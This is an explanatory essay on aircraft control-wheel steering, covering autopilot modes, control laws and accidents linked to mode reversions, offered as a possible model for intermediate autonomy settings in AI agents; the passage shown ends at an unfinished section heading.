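# Autopilot Control-Wheel Steering as a Model for Intermediate Autonomy Settings in AI Agents

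## What do the three positions of an autopilot do, and who is in control in each?

Control-wheel steering (CWS) is an autopilot mode in which the pilot sets the aircraft's attitude (its orientation in the air) by applying pressure to the control wheel, and the autopilot then holds that attitude. On autopilots that have it, CWS lies between OFF, where the pilot flies by hand, and command mode (CMD), where the autopilot flies to an altitude, heading or route the pilot has selected. The question is whether this three-position design would work as a template for letting people adjust how much control they have over AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, toward a goal a person has set. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent changes things outside the conversation. People who use agents often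 want something between doing a job themselves and handing over all of it, and airline pilots have had such a middle position for about half a century.

### Attitude and the two loops

An autopilot mainly manages two angles. Pitch is the angle of the nose above or below the horizon, and bank is the sideways tilt of the wings. A pilot changes pitch by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. Turning the wheel on top of the column moves the ailerons on the wings and changes bank, which makes the aircraft turn. A raised nose usually goes with a climb, but at any given pitch the aircraft may climb, fly level or sink, depending on engine thrust.

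An autopilot handles all this with two control loops, one inside the other. The inner loop compares the aircraft's actual attitude with a target attitude and moves the elevator and ailerons to reduce the difference. A target is whatever the automation is meant to reach or keep. The outer loop's target might be an altitude, a compass heading or a line on a map, and its output is the inner loop's target attitude. Suppose an aircraft is at 9,000 feet and the pilot has selected 10,000. The outer loop computes a nose-up pitch for the climb, then reduces it as the aircraft nears 10,000 feet. Meanwhile, the inner loop corrects for each bump in the air on a much shorter timescale, without using altitude in its calculations.

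*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C for manufacturers, makes the same division. The flight guidance system, the FAA's term for the autopilot and related systems, closes the inner loop, and the flight management computer commonly supplies steering orders from outside it. *Control Augmentation for Lateral Control Wheel Steering* (Foulkes, 1981), a design study for NASA, applies the same scheme to CWS. The automatic system forms the inner loop and deals with disturbances, while the pilot closes the outer loop by watching the flight displays and choosing where the aircraft should go. The pilot in CWS therefore does by eye and hand what the automatic outer loop does in CMD.

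### OFF, CWS and CMD in two cockpits

The Lockheed L-1011, a three-engined airliner of the early 1970s, had two autopilots, A and B, each with a three-position paddle-shaped lever on the panel below the windscreen. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011, Eastern Airlines Flight 401, N310EA*, raising a paddle halfway engaged CWS and raising it to the top engaged Command. Moving the paddle to OFF, or pressing a switch on either control wheel, disengaged the autopilot.

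With the paddle at OFF, the pilot moved the control surfaces manually with the wheel and column. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1973) described a halfway position in which the autopilot stabilized the aircraft's attitude and the crew changed that attitude with light forces on the wheel. At the top position, the autopilot had what the NTSB called "total control", following the heading, pitch or navigation inputs that the crew had selected.

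The NTSB also called CWS the basic mode of the L-1011's autopilot, and command mode is built on it. In CWS, the pilot commands an inner control loop. Command mode keeps that loop but replaces the pilot with an automatic outer loop. The paddle obscures this relationship because it makes CWS look like a compromise between the other two positions.

Boeing's 737 uses buttons instead of the L-1011's paddles. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021) describes a CMD switch and a CWS switch for each of the plane's two autopilots, and a separate control to disengage. The switches light up when the pilot pushes them. OFF has no button of its own and is the condition in which neither autopilot is engaged.

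OFF, CWS and CMD are modes, which are states of the system that determine how it treats the same human input. In OFF, an eight-pound pull on the column deflects the elevator until the pilot lets go. In CWS, the same pull raises the pitch target, and the new target remains after the pilot lets go. In CMD, a pull works against what the autopilot is already doing, and the result depends on the aircraft and on how hard the pilot pulls.

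The three positions allow more than three combinations of control, because pitch and roll, the motion that changes bank, can be in different modes. The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* says the autopilot can operate in CMD, in CWS or in a combination of both. The display in front of each pilot shows "CWS P" when pitch is in control-wheel steering and "CWS R" when roll is. Flaps 2 Approach's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS) Explained*, an article on a flight-simulation website, quotes Boeing's training manual as saying that a pilot may climb or descend with the column while the autopilot steers to a selected heading or along the programmed route. In that case the pilot controls pitch and the autopilot controls roll.

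On a 737, pushing a CMD button engages CWS on any axis for which no pitch or roll mode is selected, so the CMD light can be on while the pilot sets the target with the wheel or column. When an aircraft in CWS pitch approaches the altitude selected on the panel, the autopilot leaves CWS, levels off and holds that altitude.

On the L-1011, the paddle's position also only partly indicated the mode on each axis. Altitude hold is an outer-loop function, since its target is a height and the pitch has to vary to keep it. Yet the NTSB noted that the crew could engage it with the paddle at either CWS or Command. An L-1011 with its paddle at CWS might therefore be holding an altitude automatically while the pilot steered with the wheel. Or its pitch might be in plain attitude stabilization while the autopilot turned to a selected heading, a combination that appears in the NTSB's account of one fatal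 accident.

### How pressure on the wheel becomes a target

Several designs have been called control-wheel steering. *Control Wheel Steering System for Aircraft Automatic Pilots* (Devlin, 1974), a patent assigned to Sperry Rand, describes the type most relevant here, which was designed for autopilots whose basic mode is to hold an attitude or a flight path angle. All commercial transports of the day had autopilots of this kind. Sensors measure the force on the wheel or column. Force below a threshold has no effect. Above the threshold, the signal goes to an integrator, which adds up its input over time and moves the attitude target at a rate proportional to the force.

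For pitch, with a pull counted as positive, a simplified version of the law has two parts. The first concerns the target:

rate of change of target pitch = k(F − F₀) while F is greater than F₀, and zero otherwise

Here F is the force on the column, F₀ is the threshold, and k fixes how fast the target moves for each pound beyond it. A push works the same way with the signs reversed. The second part concerns the elevator:

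elevator command = K × (target pitch − actual pitch) − D × (rate at which pitch is changing)

The first term drives the nose toward the target, harder when the gap is larger. The second, a damping term, reduces the command when the nose is moving quickly, so the aircraft settles at the target without overshooting.

Suppose k is 0.5 degrees per second per pound, the threshold F₀ is 2 pounds, and the aircraft's nose starts 2 degrees above the horizon. The pilot pulls with 8 pounds of force for two seconds. Six of those pounds are above the threshold, so the target pitch rises at 3 degrees per second, from 2 degrees to 8. When the pilot lets go, the force falls below the threshold, the target stops moving, and the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft at 8 degrees of pitch. The hold is this last phase, in which the automation maintains the last target after the person stops giving input.

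Now a gust pushes the nose down to 6 degrees, and the pilot does not touch the controls. The target is still 8, so the gap is 2 degrees. If K is 1.5, the law commands 3 degrees of nose-up elevator. A moment later the nose is back at 7 degrees and rising at 1 degree per second. If D is 1, the command is now 1.5 minus 1, or half a degree, and the correction fades as the nose approaches 8.

In OFF, the pilot has to correct for the same gust. A well-designed aircraft has some natural tendency to recover, but toward the speed for which the pilot has trimmed it (set the controls so that they need no steady force), not toward any particular pitch angle. To get back to 8 degrees promptly, the pilot has to notice the drop, pull back, and ease off at the right moment, then do it again for the next gust.

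Engineers call this kind of control law rate command/attitude hold, because force or deflection commands a rate of attitude change and letting go holds the current attitude. Ema and Mizukura (1999), in *On Improvement of Manual Control Qualities for Rate Command/Attitude Hold Control System*, contrast it with pitch command/attitude hold, in which each stick deflection commands a specific pitch.

Working systems need more than the two equations above. If the aircraft needs some steady elevator to stay at its target pitch, a command proportional to the gap between actual and target pitch can supply it only while a gap remains. Foulkes's design for bank therefore also added up the error over time, so that a small, persistent gap would produce a growing correction. A second problem is that the aircraft lags behind its target during a pull, so it may be passing through 6 degrees when the target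 has reached 8. A pilot who lets go at 6 degrees, wanting to stay there, will see the nose keep rising. Devlin added a boost signal that started the aircraft moving earlier, so that its actual attitude stayed close to the commanded one. Devlin also slowed the pilot's input slightly, by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, to keep the pilot and machine from setting up an oscillation.

Foulkes found a related fault in NASA's piloted simulator. In ordinary use, 15 degrees of wheel for three seconds commanded about 20 degrees of bank, which the aircraft reached and held. But at around 210 knots with the flaps up, a pilot using full wheel could move the target bank angle faster than the aircraft could roll. When the pilot asked for a change of 50 or 60 degrees, the response became unstable. Foulkes fixed this by limiting the target's movement to 10 degrees per second. An intermediate mode like this works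 well only if a person can't set targets much faster than the machine can reach them.

Devlin's patent mainly addressed disagreement between duplicate force sensors. Both sensors had to exceed the threshold before the pilot's force changed the target, so a single failure was less likely to push the nose down while nobody was touching the wheel. But only one channel had to reach the maximum permitted attitude for both to stop accepting further force in that direction.

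Another exception to holding the bank angle at which the pilot lets go applies when the wings are nearly level. On the 737, Flaps 2 Approach explains, letting go at 6 degrees of bank or less normally makes the autopilot roll the wings level and hold the heading, rather than continue a gentle turn. Foulkes used a threshold of 2.5 degrees, below which the system brought the bank smoothly to zero and then held the aircraft's track over the ground. Both designs in effect assume that a pilot who lets go when nearly level wanted to be level. The assumption is usually right and saves the pilot some small corrections, but it means the autopilot sometimes holds what the pilot probably intended rather than the exact bank angle at release.

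### Whose targets, and how abstract

The pilot chooses the target in both CWS and CMD, so the three positions do not correspond to human control, shared control and machine control. In CWS the target is a pitch and a bank, which the pilot sets by applying force to the wheel. In CMD it is an altitude, a heading or a route in the flight management computer, which the pilot enters with knobs, buttons and a keyboard. The autopilot pursues both kinds of target with the same inner loop, but CMD targets are more abstract, meaning that more steps of calculation separate them from the movement of a control surface.

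These two differences usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but one can occur without the other. NASA and Boeing tested alternatives on a research 737. In one configuration that Foulkes describes, turning the wheel changed a target bank angle, much as in the example above. In another, it changed a target curvature, the tightness of the turn over the ground. The system multiplied that curvature by the square of the ground speed to get the sideways acceleration needed for the turn, computed the bank angle that would produce it, and sent that angle to the inner loop.

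The difference shows up when the wind changes. An aircraft flying a turn of 5,000 metres radius at a ground speed of 100 metres per second needs an acceleration of 100² ÷ 5,000, or 2 metres per second squared, which a bank of roughly 11.5 degrees supplies. If a tailwind raises the ground speed to 120 metres per second, a system that holds the bank angle lets the turn widen to a radius of about 7,200 metres. A system that holds the curvature increases the bank to around 16 degrees and stays on the original circle. (These figures are illustrative too.) The pilot made the same wheel input in both cases, but the aircraft's path depended on which quantity the designers had chosen to hold.

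A less abstract target leaves more for the pilot to manage. An autopilot that holds only attitude doesn't hold altitude or speed. The NTSB pointed out that, in the L-1011's attitude stabilization mode, changing thrust without a matching change of pitch directly changes vertical speed. If power is reduced while the autopilot holds the nose at a constant angle, the aircraft descends. The autopilot is still working correctly, because the pitch is where the pilot left it. Flaps 2 Approach gives a similar caution about speed on the 737, which has no speed protection in CWS except in the engine setting for take-off and go-around. If thrust is too low for the climb the pilot has set up, the autopilot keeps the nose up while the aircraft loses speed.

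In severe turbulence, it can be better for the autopilot to hold attitude than altitude. The pressure that the altimeter senses can fluctuate, and an autopilot holding altitude will pitch the aircraft up and down in response. Flaps 2 Approach transcribes procedures from Ryanair's training manual that recommend CWS in these conditions, with altitude hold off and the automatic throttle disengaged. The aircraft then keeps a steady attitude, and the crew accepts some variation in height. According to the reference article *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)*, manufacturers and many operators give the same advice for moderate to severe turbulence. A pilot who switches from CMD to CWS here does so because the outer loop, which holds altitude, has become a nuisance, not out of a preference for more manual control. CWS removes that loop and keeps the attitude hold.

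### Who is in control in CWS?

The FAA states in paragraph 68 of its circular that in CWS "the pilot is in control of the aircraft, rather than the FGS" (flight guidance system). It considers CWS operationally identical to manual flight because the pilot controls the flight path and speed in both, and only the mechanism that moves the control surfaces differs. In CWS, the system issues no automatic commands, except possibly for trim.

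This affects certification. The circular's material on speed protection and autopilot accuracy applies to modes in which the system controls the flight path. It does not apply to CWS unless the manufacturer has specifically provided those features in that mode. The FAA expects the system to meet a certain standard of flying in CMD, but leaves that to the pilot in CWS, where it expects the system to be pleasant and safe to fly through, with no nuisance oscillation, no large jumps in control force, and acceptable behaviour in a stall.

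If CWS is the same as manual flight, though, it is hard to see what makes it intermediate. The FAA's description also fits poorly with how the equipment works. In the transport autopilots that Devlin described, feedback stabilizes the attitude in every operating mode, including CWS. By any ordinary standard, a 737's autopilot issues an automatic command when it rolls the aircraft level from 5 degrees of bank or corrects for a gust while the pilot's hands are off the wheel.

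The term "CWS" is confusing partly because it is used for different periods. In Devlin's patent, the system is in CWS mode only while the pilot's force exceeds the threshold. When the pilot lets go, it returns to what Devlin calls the autopilot mode, which includes simple attitude hold. On the panels of the L-1011 and the 737, "CWS" covers both the push and the hold that follows. The FAA's account fits the push very well, since the pilot is flying then and the autopilot acts as a sort of power steering. It fits the hold less well, because when a pilot lets go for a minute in CWS, the autopilot provides a hold that manual flight does not.

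The FAA's position is still defensible if "in control" means choosing the flight path and being responsible for it. An attitude hold does not choose a destination or detect terrain. The pilot must keep judging whether 8 degrees of pitch is still appropriate, because no outer loop will change it if it isn't. On this reading, CWS is manual for decisions about the path and automatic for holding the last attitude. The attitude hold makes it an intermediate mode, because the autopilot continuously stabilizes the aircraft and leaves the pilot with choices that come every few seconds or minutes.

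A CWS target therefore goes out of date quickly. A route can be right for hours, and an altitude can be right until air traffic control changes it, but a pitch angle chosen for a climb is wrong as soon as the aircraft should level off. Even when used correctly, CWS relies on the pilot to pay attention to the path while removing the constant small corrections that would otherwise keep the pilot's hands and eyes on the job.

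The FAA does expect CWS to limit the pilot's bank and pitch to what normal operation needs, typically 35 degrees of bank, 20 degrees of nose-up pitch and 10 degrees of nose-down. Limits that a pilot can physically overcome with enough force are sometimes called "soft limits". The FAA also expects the pilot to be able to reach full movement of the control surfaces in CWS without excessive force. Devlin's design was stricter within its own mode. At the maximum bank, 30 degrees in the patent's example, further force in the same direction did nothing, and the aircraft held that bank until the pilot turned the wheel the other way. A pilot who needed more bank could still disengage the autopilot.

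### Three systems that resemble CWS

Touch control steering is the most likely source of confusion, because some manufacturers label it CWS. The pilot holds down a button on the control wheel, which disconnects the autopilot's servos (the motors that move the controls) without switching the autopilot off, and flies by hand. When the pilot releases the button, the servos reconnect and the autopilot resumes its previous modes, taking the new attitude as its starting point. In terms of the three positions, this is a brief period of OFF during CMD. Pilots use it for small adjustments, such as slowing a climb near the assigned altitude or going around a small cloud. Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) describes a current system of this type, in which pressing the autopilot disconnect button for five seconds disengages the pitch and roll servos, and a white "CW" replaces the "AP" on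 the display during the manoeuvre.

In supervisory override, the pilot presses no button but pushes hard enough to overpower the engaged servo, while the autopilot stays on. When the pilot lets go, the autopilot takes over again with its earlier mode selections. If it was set to hold an altitude, the pilot's change in altitude would presumably be temporary, and a lasting change would need a new setting on the panel.

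The third relative is fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. On Airbus aircraft since the A320, moving the stick sideways in normal flight commands a rate of roll. When the stick returns to the centre, the aircraft keeps its bank, up to 33 degrees. For this reason, pilots of other aircraft often call CWS "Airbus mode", according to *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)*.

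| System | While the pilot applies force | After the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|
| CWS | The autopilot moves the surfaces to follow a changing attitude target | The autopilot holds the last attitude |
| Touch control steering | The pilot moves the surfaces directly, with the servos disconnected | The autopilot resumes its earlier modes from the new attitude |
| Supervisory override | The pilot overpowers servos that remain engaged | The autopilot resumes its earlier modes |
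| Airbus fly-by-wire, normal law | Computers move the surfaces to produce the commanded roll rate and load factor, within limits | The aircraft keeps its bank, up to 33 degrees, and roughly its flight path |

CWS and the Airbus system are less alike in pitch. Moving an Airbus stick forward or back commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which passengers feel as heaviness or lightness. Centring the stick commands a load factor of one, so the aircraft tends to continue along its path, and its pitch angle may change to allow that.

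The limits differ more sharply. In normal law, the set of rules that applies when everything is working, Airbus computers guard against excessive bank, pitch, load factor and speed, and against flying at an angle to the airflow that would stall the wing. The pilot cannot override these protections by pulling harder. The protections depend on working sensors and computers, and certain failures put the aircraft into other laws with fewer protections or none. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 is closer to the soft limits of CWS, because its controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by using more force.

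An Airbus also flies this way by hand without the pilot selecting it from a panel, and the autopilot is a separate system. With the autopilot off, an Airbus that is working normally still holds its bank when the pilot lets go of the stick. On a 737, the pilot has to press the CWS button to get this behavior.

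## What has gone wrong when crews used the middle position?

A pilot can also end up in CWS without pressing a button. On the L-1011, and on 737s built before about 2015, enough force on the column or wheel could switch the autopilot from a command mode to CWS. This is a reversion, a change to a less capable mode that the person did not explicitly select. Most of the best-documented accidents and incidents involving CWS began with a reversion, so the crews were usually in a middle position they had not chosen.

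### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 with 176 people aboard was approaching Miami from New York. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light confirming that the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. They abandoned the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and turned west over the Everglades to work on the problem. Investigators reconstructed the next six minutes from the cockpit voice recorder and a new type of digital flight data recorder. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) gives the times to the second.

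At 11:36 p.m. the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. Pilots who testified at the public hearing thought the first officer would have put autopilot B in Command, with altitude hold on and a heading selected. The first officer then took out the lens of the faulty light and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain told the second officer to go down into a bay below the cockpit and check the nose gear through an optical sight. At about that moment, 288 seconds before impact, the recorder registered a slight downward movement that set the aircraft descending at 200 feet per minute. The NTSB found that the autopilot's pitch control was in CWS from then on.

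The NTSB could only suggest how altitude hold was cancelled, calling it "conceivable" that the captain had pressed against the column while turning to speak to the second officer. A 15-pound push was enough to cancel altitude hold on autopilot A, but autopilot B took 20 pounds because the aircraft had mismatched pitch computers. With either autopilot, pitch would then have gone into plain attitude hold.

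The paddle on the panel would not have moved when altitude hold disengaged. If the captain had instead turned the wheel with enough force, the paddle would have dropped from Command to the CWS position, so the L-1011's main autopilot control showed a reversion in roll but not in pitch. Losing altitude hold also did not trigger the warning for a disconnected command mode. The only normal signs were that a light below the windscreen went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from each pilot's panel.

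The mismatched computers could have made this worse. If autopilot A was engaged, a push of 15 to 20 pounds would have cleared "ALT" from the captain's panel but left it showing on the first officer's, though the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. The NTSB believed that B was engaged, in which case both panels would have been correct, and it concluded that the mismatch was not critical.

The aircraft lost 100 feet. About 30 seconds later, someone corrected this with a small pitch-up as the first officer set a new heading the controller had requested. He must have looked at the autopilot panel to do that, and the NTSB thought he should have been aware of the selected modes. For the rest of the flight, the autopilot steered to a heading and held the pitch set by the last touch on the column.

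A series of power reductions began 160 seconds before impact. The NTSB tested the automatic throttle and ruled it out as the cause. It believed that one or both pilots had pulled the throttles back on purpose, because the aircraft was flying faster than the 160 to 170 knots they wanted. With altitude hold on, the autopilot would have raised the nose to stay at 2,000 feet, and the aircraft would have slowed. In attitude hold, the aircraft descended instead. Slight nose-down movements of the controls added to the descent, and the airspeed rose by 15 knots. If the NTSB was right about the throttles, this was a mode error, which is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another.

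At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft was 250 feet off its selected altitude, but nobody mentioned it. The alert system also had a flashing amber light, but according to the FAA, Eastern's version of the aircraft suppressed it below 2,500 feet. A minute later the Miami controller saw 900 feet on his radar display. He knew the equipment sometimes showed false altitudes for a few sweeps, so he only asked how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

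The crash killed 94 passengers and five crew members. Two more people died of their injuries more than a week later, but the regulations of the time required the NTSB to classify their injuries as nonfatal. Both bulbs in the nose-gear light had burned out, and the gear was down and locked.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and to notice the descent in time. It noted that the altimeters, vertical speed indicators and attitude displays would have shown that the aircraft was not in level flight, regardless of what the autopilot's lights indicated. The FAA's later summary says that the reason for the descent was not determined. This claim is slightly stronger than the NTSB's account, which attributed the descent to reduced power and slight nose-down inputs. Nobody established how altitude hold disengaged, and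 the captain's push remains a hypothesis.

The NTSB also found that neither the crew nor other Eastern pilots knew how little force it took to change the aircraft's attitude in CWS. Eastern's training covered the mode, but its procedures did not permit pilots to fly in it and required command modes for all operations. The NTSB thought this restriction might have compromised pilots' ability to use and understand CWS, though it judged the training programme adequate overall. The rule kept pilots from practising in CWS even though a push on the column would still put them in it.

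### Reversions on the 737

In a later case, the flight data recorder did capture an accidental push. *B738, en-route, Arabian Sea, 2010*, a summary of an Indian investigation published on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes an Air India Express 737-800 cruising at 37,000 feet at night between Dubai and Pune. While the captain was out of the cockpit, the first officer pushed the control column forward as he adjusted his seat, which activated CWS pitch. After a brief pause the push continued, and the aircraft dived. The first officer told investigators that he panicked when the warnings began and could neither control the aircraft nor open the cockpit door.

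The captain used the emergency entry system to get back in, at about 35,000 feet. The nose reached 22 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft exceeded its maximum operating speed for 37 seconds. The captain pulled on the column with about 125 pounds of force while the autopilot was still engaged, then disconnected it shortly afterwards. The aircraft had lost nearly 7,000 feet in a little over 30 seconds. None of the 113 people aboard was hurt.

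This makes the NTSB's hypothesis about Flight 401 more plausible, since it shows that a pilot busy with something else can push an airliner into CWS, although the aircraft and autopilot were different. The Indian investigators blamed the first officer's handling and his lack of training in recovering the aircraft with the automation on. They recommended action against the crew and a review of simulator training, but made no recommendation about the autopilot. Patel, India's civil aviation minister, told parliament that the co-pilot had mishandled the column "in fully automated mode", but pitch was no longer fully automated once the push took effect.

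Sometimes the crew can't say what caused the reversion. *Awareness and Actions a' La Mode* (2018), issue 456 of the NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's newsletter, prints a report from a 737 crew descending towards Denver. They had to stay at 17,000 feet until they passed a point called DANDD. Shortly before it, the autopilot dropped its programmed vertical mode and went to CWS pitch, and the aircraft was at nearly 16,000 feet before the pilots noticed. The captain disconnected the autopilot and climbed back to 17,000 feet before reaching DANDD. Neither pilot mentioned touching the column, and the captain wrote that they still did not know what had happened. Their aircraft made no sound when it entered CWS pitch, so the captain's only remedy was to watch the display "like a hawk".

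Two other reports in the same issue describe similar events without CWS. The crew of an Embraer regional jet had started a descent to 3,000 feet when the autopilot changed to its basic pitch mode. The aircraft began to climb and lost about 20 knots, and the pilots noticed only when they were about 900 feet above their assigned altitude. On an approach to New York's Kennedy airport, a 737-800 left its programmed descent path while both pilots were looking for nearby traffic, and ended up 500 feet low. An unnoticed reversion can evidently take an aircraft off its altitude whether or not the autopilot reverts to CWS.

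The worst accident linked to a 737 autopilot's change into CWS involved its roll mode. Flash Airlines Flight 604, a 737-300, took off from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt on the night of 3 January 2004 and crashed into the Red Sea. All 148 people aboard died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Boeing 737-3Q8 SU-ZCF, Saturday 3 January 2004*. The crew had clearance for a climbing left turn. *case study flash airlines 604*, on the pilots' website Code7700, reports that the autopilot engaged at 2:43:59 and its roll mode changed to CWS, which would have dropped the selected heading. One second later the first officer announced, "Autopilot in command sir." A second after that the captain exclaimed sharply, and then the autopilot's disconnect warning sounded.

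*U.S. Summary Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident*, from the US team that took part in the Egyptian investigation, describes the change to CWS as normal behaviour for the 737. The captain had not been closely following the flight director, which displays the steering that the selected mode calls for, so the autopilot engaged in CWS for roll instead of turning to the heading. The US team thought that the captain might not have expected or understood this, and that he was probably referring to it when he said, "see what the aircraft did?" It thought he most likely stopped watching the attitude display because he was surprised and was trying to get the heading mode back.

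The aircraft was by then rolling to the right over dark water, too slowly for the pilots to feel. Neither of them mentioned it for 24 seconds. The captain then made mostly rightward inputs, and the bank reached 111 degrees. The US team concluded that he had become spatially disoriented, meaning that his sense of which way was up no longer matched the aircraft's attitude. It also concluded that the first officer failed to take over in time.

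The Egyptian investigators, who led the inquiry, did not accept this. FlightGlobal's *Egyptians highlight variety of possible technical failings* reported that they found no conclusive evidence of a probable cause and offered several scenarios, while France and the United States blamed disorientation. The US team included advisers from Boeing and Honeywell, which had an interest in clearing the equipment, but it gave detailed reasons why the recorded control movements did not fit the proposed faults. Even if the US account is right, CWS distracted the crew but did not roll the aircraft over, because the autopilot was off by then.

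### Which faults belong to CWS?

In the 1990s the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued that mode errors were changing as cockpit automation became able to change modes on its own. With a simpler machine, a person typically makes a mode error by doing something that would have been right in another mode. When the machine can change its own mode, the error is more often a failure to act, because the person has no reason to think anything needs correcting. The Denver crew made this second kind of error. They gave no wrong command, but they did not intervene for about 1,000 feet. The pilots of Flight 401 may have made both kinds, first by reducing power as though altitude hold were on and then by not responding to the descent.

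On this view, the main fault in the Eastern and Denver cases was how the aircraft entered CWS and how it indicated the change to the crew. The attitude hold itself seems to have worked. A pilot who had selected CWS to climb through turbulence would have wanted the same behaviour.

CWS does make an accidental input more serious, though, because the autopilot holds the result after the push ends. It cannot distinguish a deliberate push from an accidental one. The force threshold filters out light contact, but an accidental push can exceed it, as one did over the Arabian Sea.

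A broken sensor can have the same effect as a push on the control column. On 21 May 1998, a Continental Airlines DC-10 flying from Los Angeles to Honolulu was climbing through 31,000 feet when the column moved backward by itself and the nose rose. The captain disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft pitched up and down four times, making everyone on board briefly weightless, and three flight attendants suffered serious injuries. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (April 1999) traced the erroneous autopilot commands to a CWS force sensor in the first officer's column.

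The sensor converted force on the column into a voltage. Contamination had caused an intermittent short circuit, so the sensor sent a voltage even when nobody was pushing or pulling. The autopilot was supposed to disconnect if the signal exceeded 3.5 volts, but in tests the faulty sensor produced between 0.5 and 5 volts, and several times it stayed below the limit for up to a minute and a half. The check caught only signals too strong to come from a pilot, so the autopilot could not distinguish a weaker false signal from a pilot's command. The design in Devlin's 1974 patent guarded against this by requiring two sensors to agree before the target moved.

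The later oscillations occurred because the DC-10, at cruising altitude, responded up to a second after the pilots' inputs. As the pilots tried to level off, they kept correcting for motion that had already changed. The NTSB wanted airlines to replace the old sensors, whose gold-plated silver wires were the likely source of the contamination. It also wanted DC-10 crews to know about the false inputs and the lag.

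This was a failure of CWS in the narrow sense, because a force sensor can send false commands only to an autopilot that takes commands from the column.

### What should an engaged autopilot do when the pilot pushes?

Even without CWS, designers would have to decide what happens when a pilot pushes against a working autopilot. Two accidents on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 show how badly this can go when the design has no usable answer. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (May 1999) concerned an American Airlines flight in 1996 and a Japan Airlines flight in 1997. The NTSB did not identify CWS as a factor in either accident.

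The American crew was descending to 24,000 feet when the captain began to doubt that the autopilot would level off. To help it do so, the first officer turned a thumbwheel to slow the descent. Each movement of the wheel cancelled the mode that would have captured the altitude, and that mode could not resume until the wheel had been still for two seconds. The first officer moved it seven times, which kept the autopilot from leveling off. American's training staff had not known about the delay. The captain then pulled on the column and disconnected the autopilot while still pulling, and the aircraft pitched up sharply enough to injure four people.

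On the Japan Airlines flight, the captain thought the aircraft was about to exceed its maximum speed and pulled against the autopilot. At about 50 pounds of force, a monitor disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft responded all at once to the force he had built up. Four people were seriously injured, and one of them, a flight attendant, died in February 1999.

The manufacturer held that the MD-11 autopilot could not respond correctly to manual inputs, so pilots should never make them with it engaged. After the American accident, it added a general warning to its operating manual, which had previously warned against such inputs only in severe turbulence and heavy rain. The NTSB approved of the wording but did not think a warning was enough. It called the design unacceptable and asked the FAA to require changes to the MD-11, a review of all airliner autopilots, and new designs in which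 force on the controls could not cause an upset. It noted that on some airliners the autopilot already disconnected whenever the pilot's force exceeded a threshold.

By this standard, CWS had an advantage, because a pilot who pushed on a 737's column could change the pitch smoothly, without building up force that the autopilot would suddenly release. The drawback was that the pilot might not realize the autopilot had stopped flying to its target altitude.

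To avoid that problem, the FAA advises in its circular that an engaged autopilot should not revert to CWS because of an input to the column or wheel, except in capture modes, when it is levelling off at a selected altitude or lining up with a radio beam to the runway. Even then, the autopilot should return to the capture mode, or to holding its track or heading, when the pilot lets go. The exception therefore permits a temporary change, but not what apparently happened on Flight 401, where one push could end altitude hold for the rest of the flight. The circular describes one acceptable way to meet the certification rules and is not itself a rule.

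Boeing went further, at least according to pilots on the forum PPRuNe. In the thread *737 FCC Software change*, Jwscud (2015) asked why the autopilot on new 737s disconnected when a pilot overrode it, instead of going into CWS as before. Another pilot replied with text from a Boeing bulletin, which gave the reason that 737 crews "may not recognize or correctly interpret" an automatic transition to CWS. The bulletin's examples of what could cause this transition were force on the controls and engaging the autopilot while not following the flight director. The Flash Airlines aircraft had entered CWS in the second way. A third pilot added that the change applied to Rockwell Collins autopilots from the 5,234th 737 on the production line, due for delivery in January 2015.

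Boeing kept the CWS mode. One pilot explained that crews on the newer aircraft can still get CWS pitch by deselecting the current pitch mode, and the 737 MAX manual of 2021 still describes a CWS switch for each autopilot. Pushing the column now disconnects the autopilot and leaves the pilot to fly by hand. This is a more drastic result than before, but the disconnect warning makes the change much harder to miss. A crew too distracted to notice the warning would be worse off than under the old design.

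Some pilots on the thread were sorry to lose the old behaviour. One asked how anyone could fail to notice two bright, blinking yellow lights. The Denver crew's experience helps answer that, and another pilot admitted that the display could be hard to interpret when things happened fast. He said that when he ended up in CWS pitch by accident, he sometimes found it easier to switch everything off and start again. Another suggestion was to keep the reversion and add a sound. This might well have helped at Denver, where the captain complained of having no aural warning. It would be less certain to help a crew as preoccupied as Flight 401's, who did not react to the chime they had.

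The pilots also had practical uses for CWS. One liked it near the top of a climb in a heavy aircraft, when the automatic speed mode made the nose pitch repeatedly up and down. He can still use it this way by deselecting the pitch mode.

Jwscud's own use is harder to replace. When a 737 was closing on its selected altitude too fast in busy airspace, he would push on the column to reduce the rate of climb. The autopilot is then in altitude capture mode, which the pilot cannot deselect, so the push was the convenient way into CWS. On the newer aircraft, the same push disconnects the autopilot. The FAA's exception for capture modes covers this case, and Boeing could have kept the push as a way into CWS during altitude capture, with the autopilot resuming the capture as soon as the pilot let go.

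## Is autonomy a single scale with a middle?

CWS is a middle position only if OFF, CWS and CMD lie on one scale, with human control at one end and machine control at the other. The L-1011's paddle moved in a straight line, which encouraged that view. If they do lie on one scale, the designer of an AI agent can look for the point that corresponds to CWS. If not, the designer has to work out which of several separate things CWS changes.

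### Three scales

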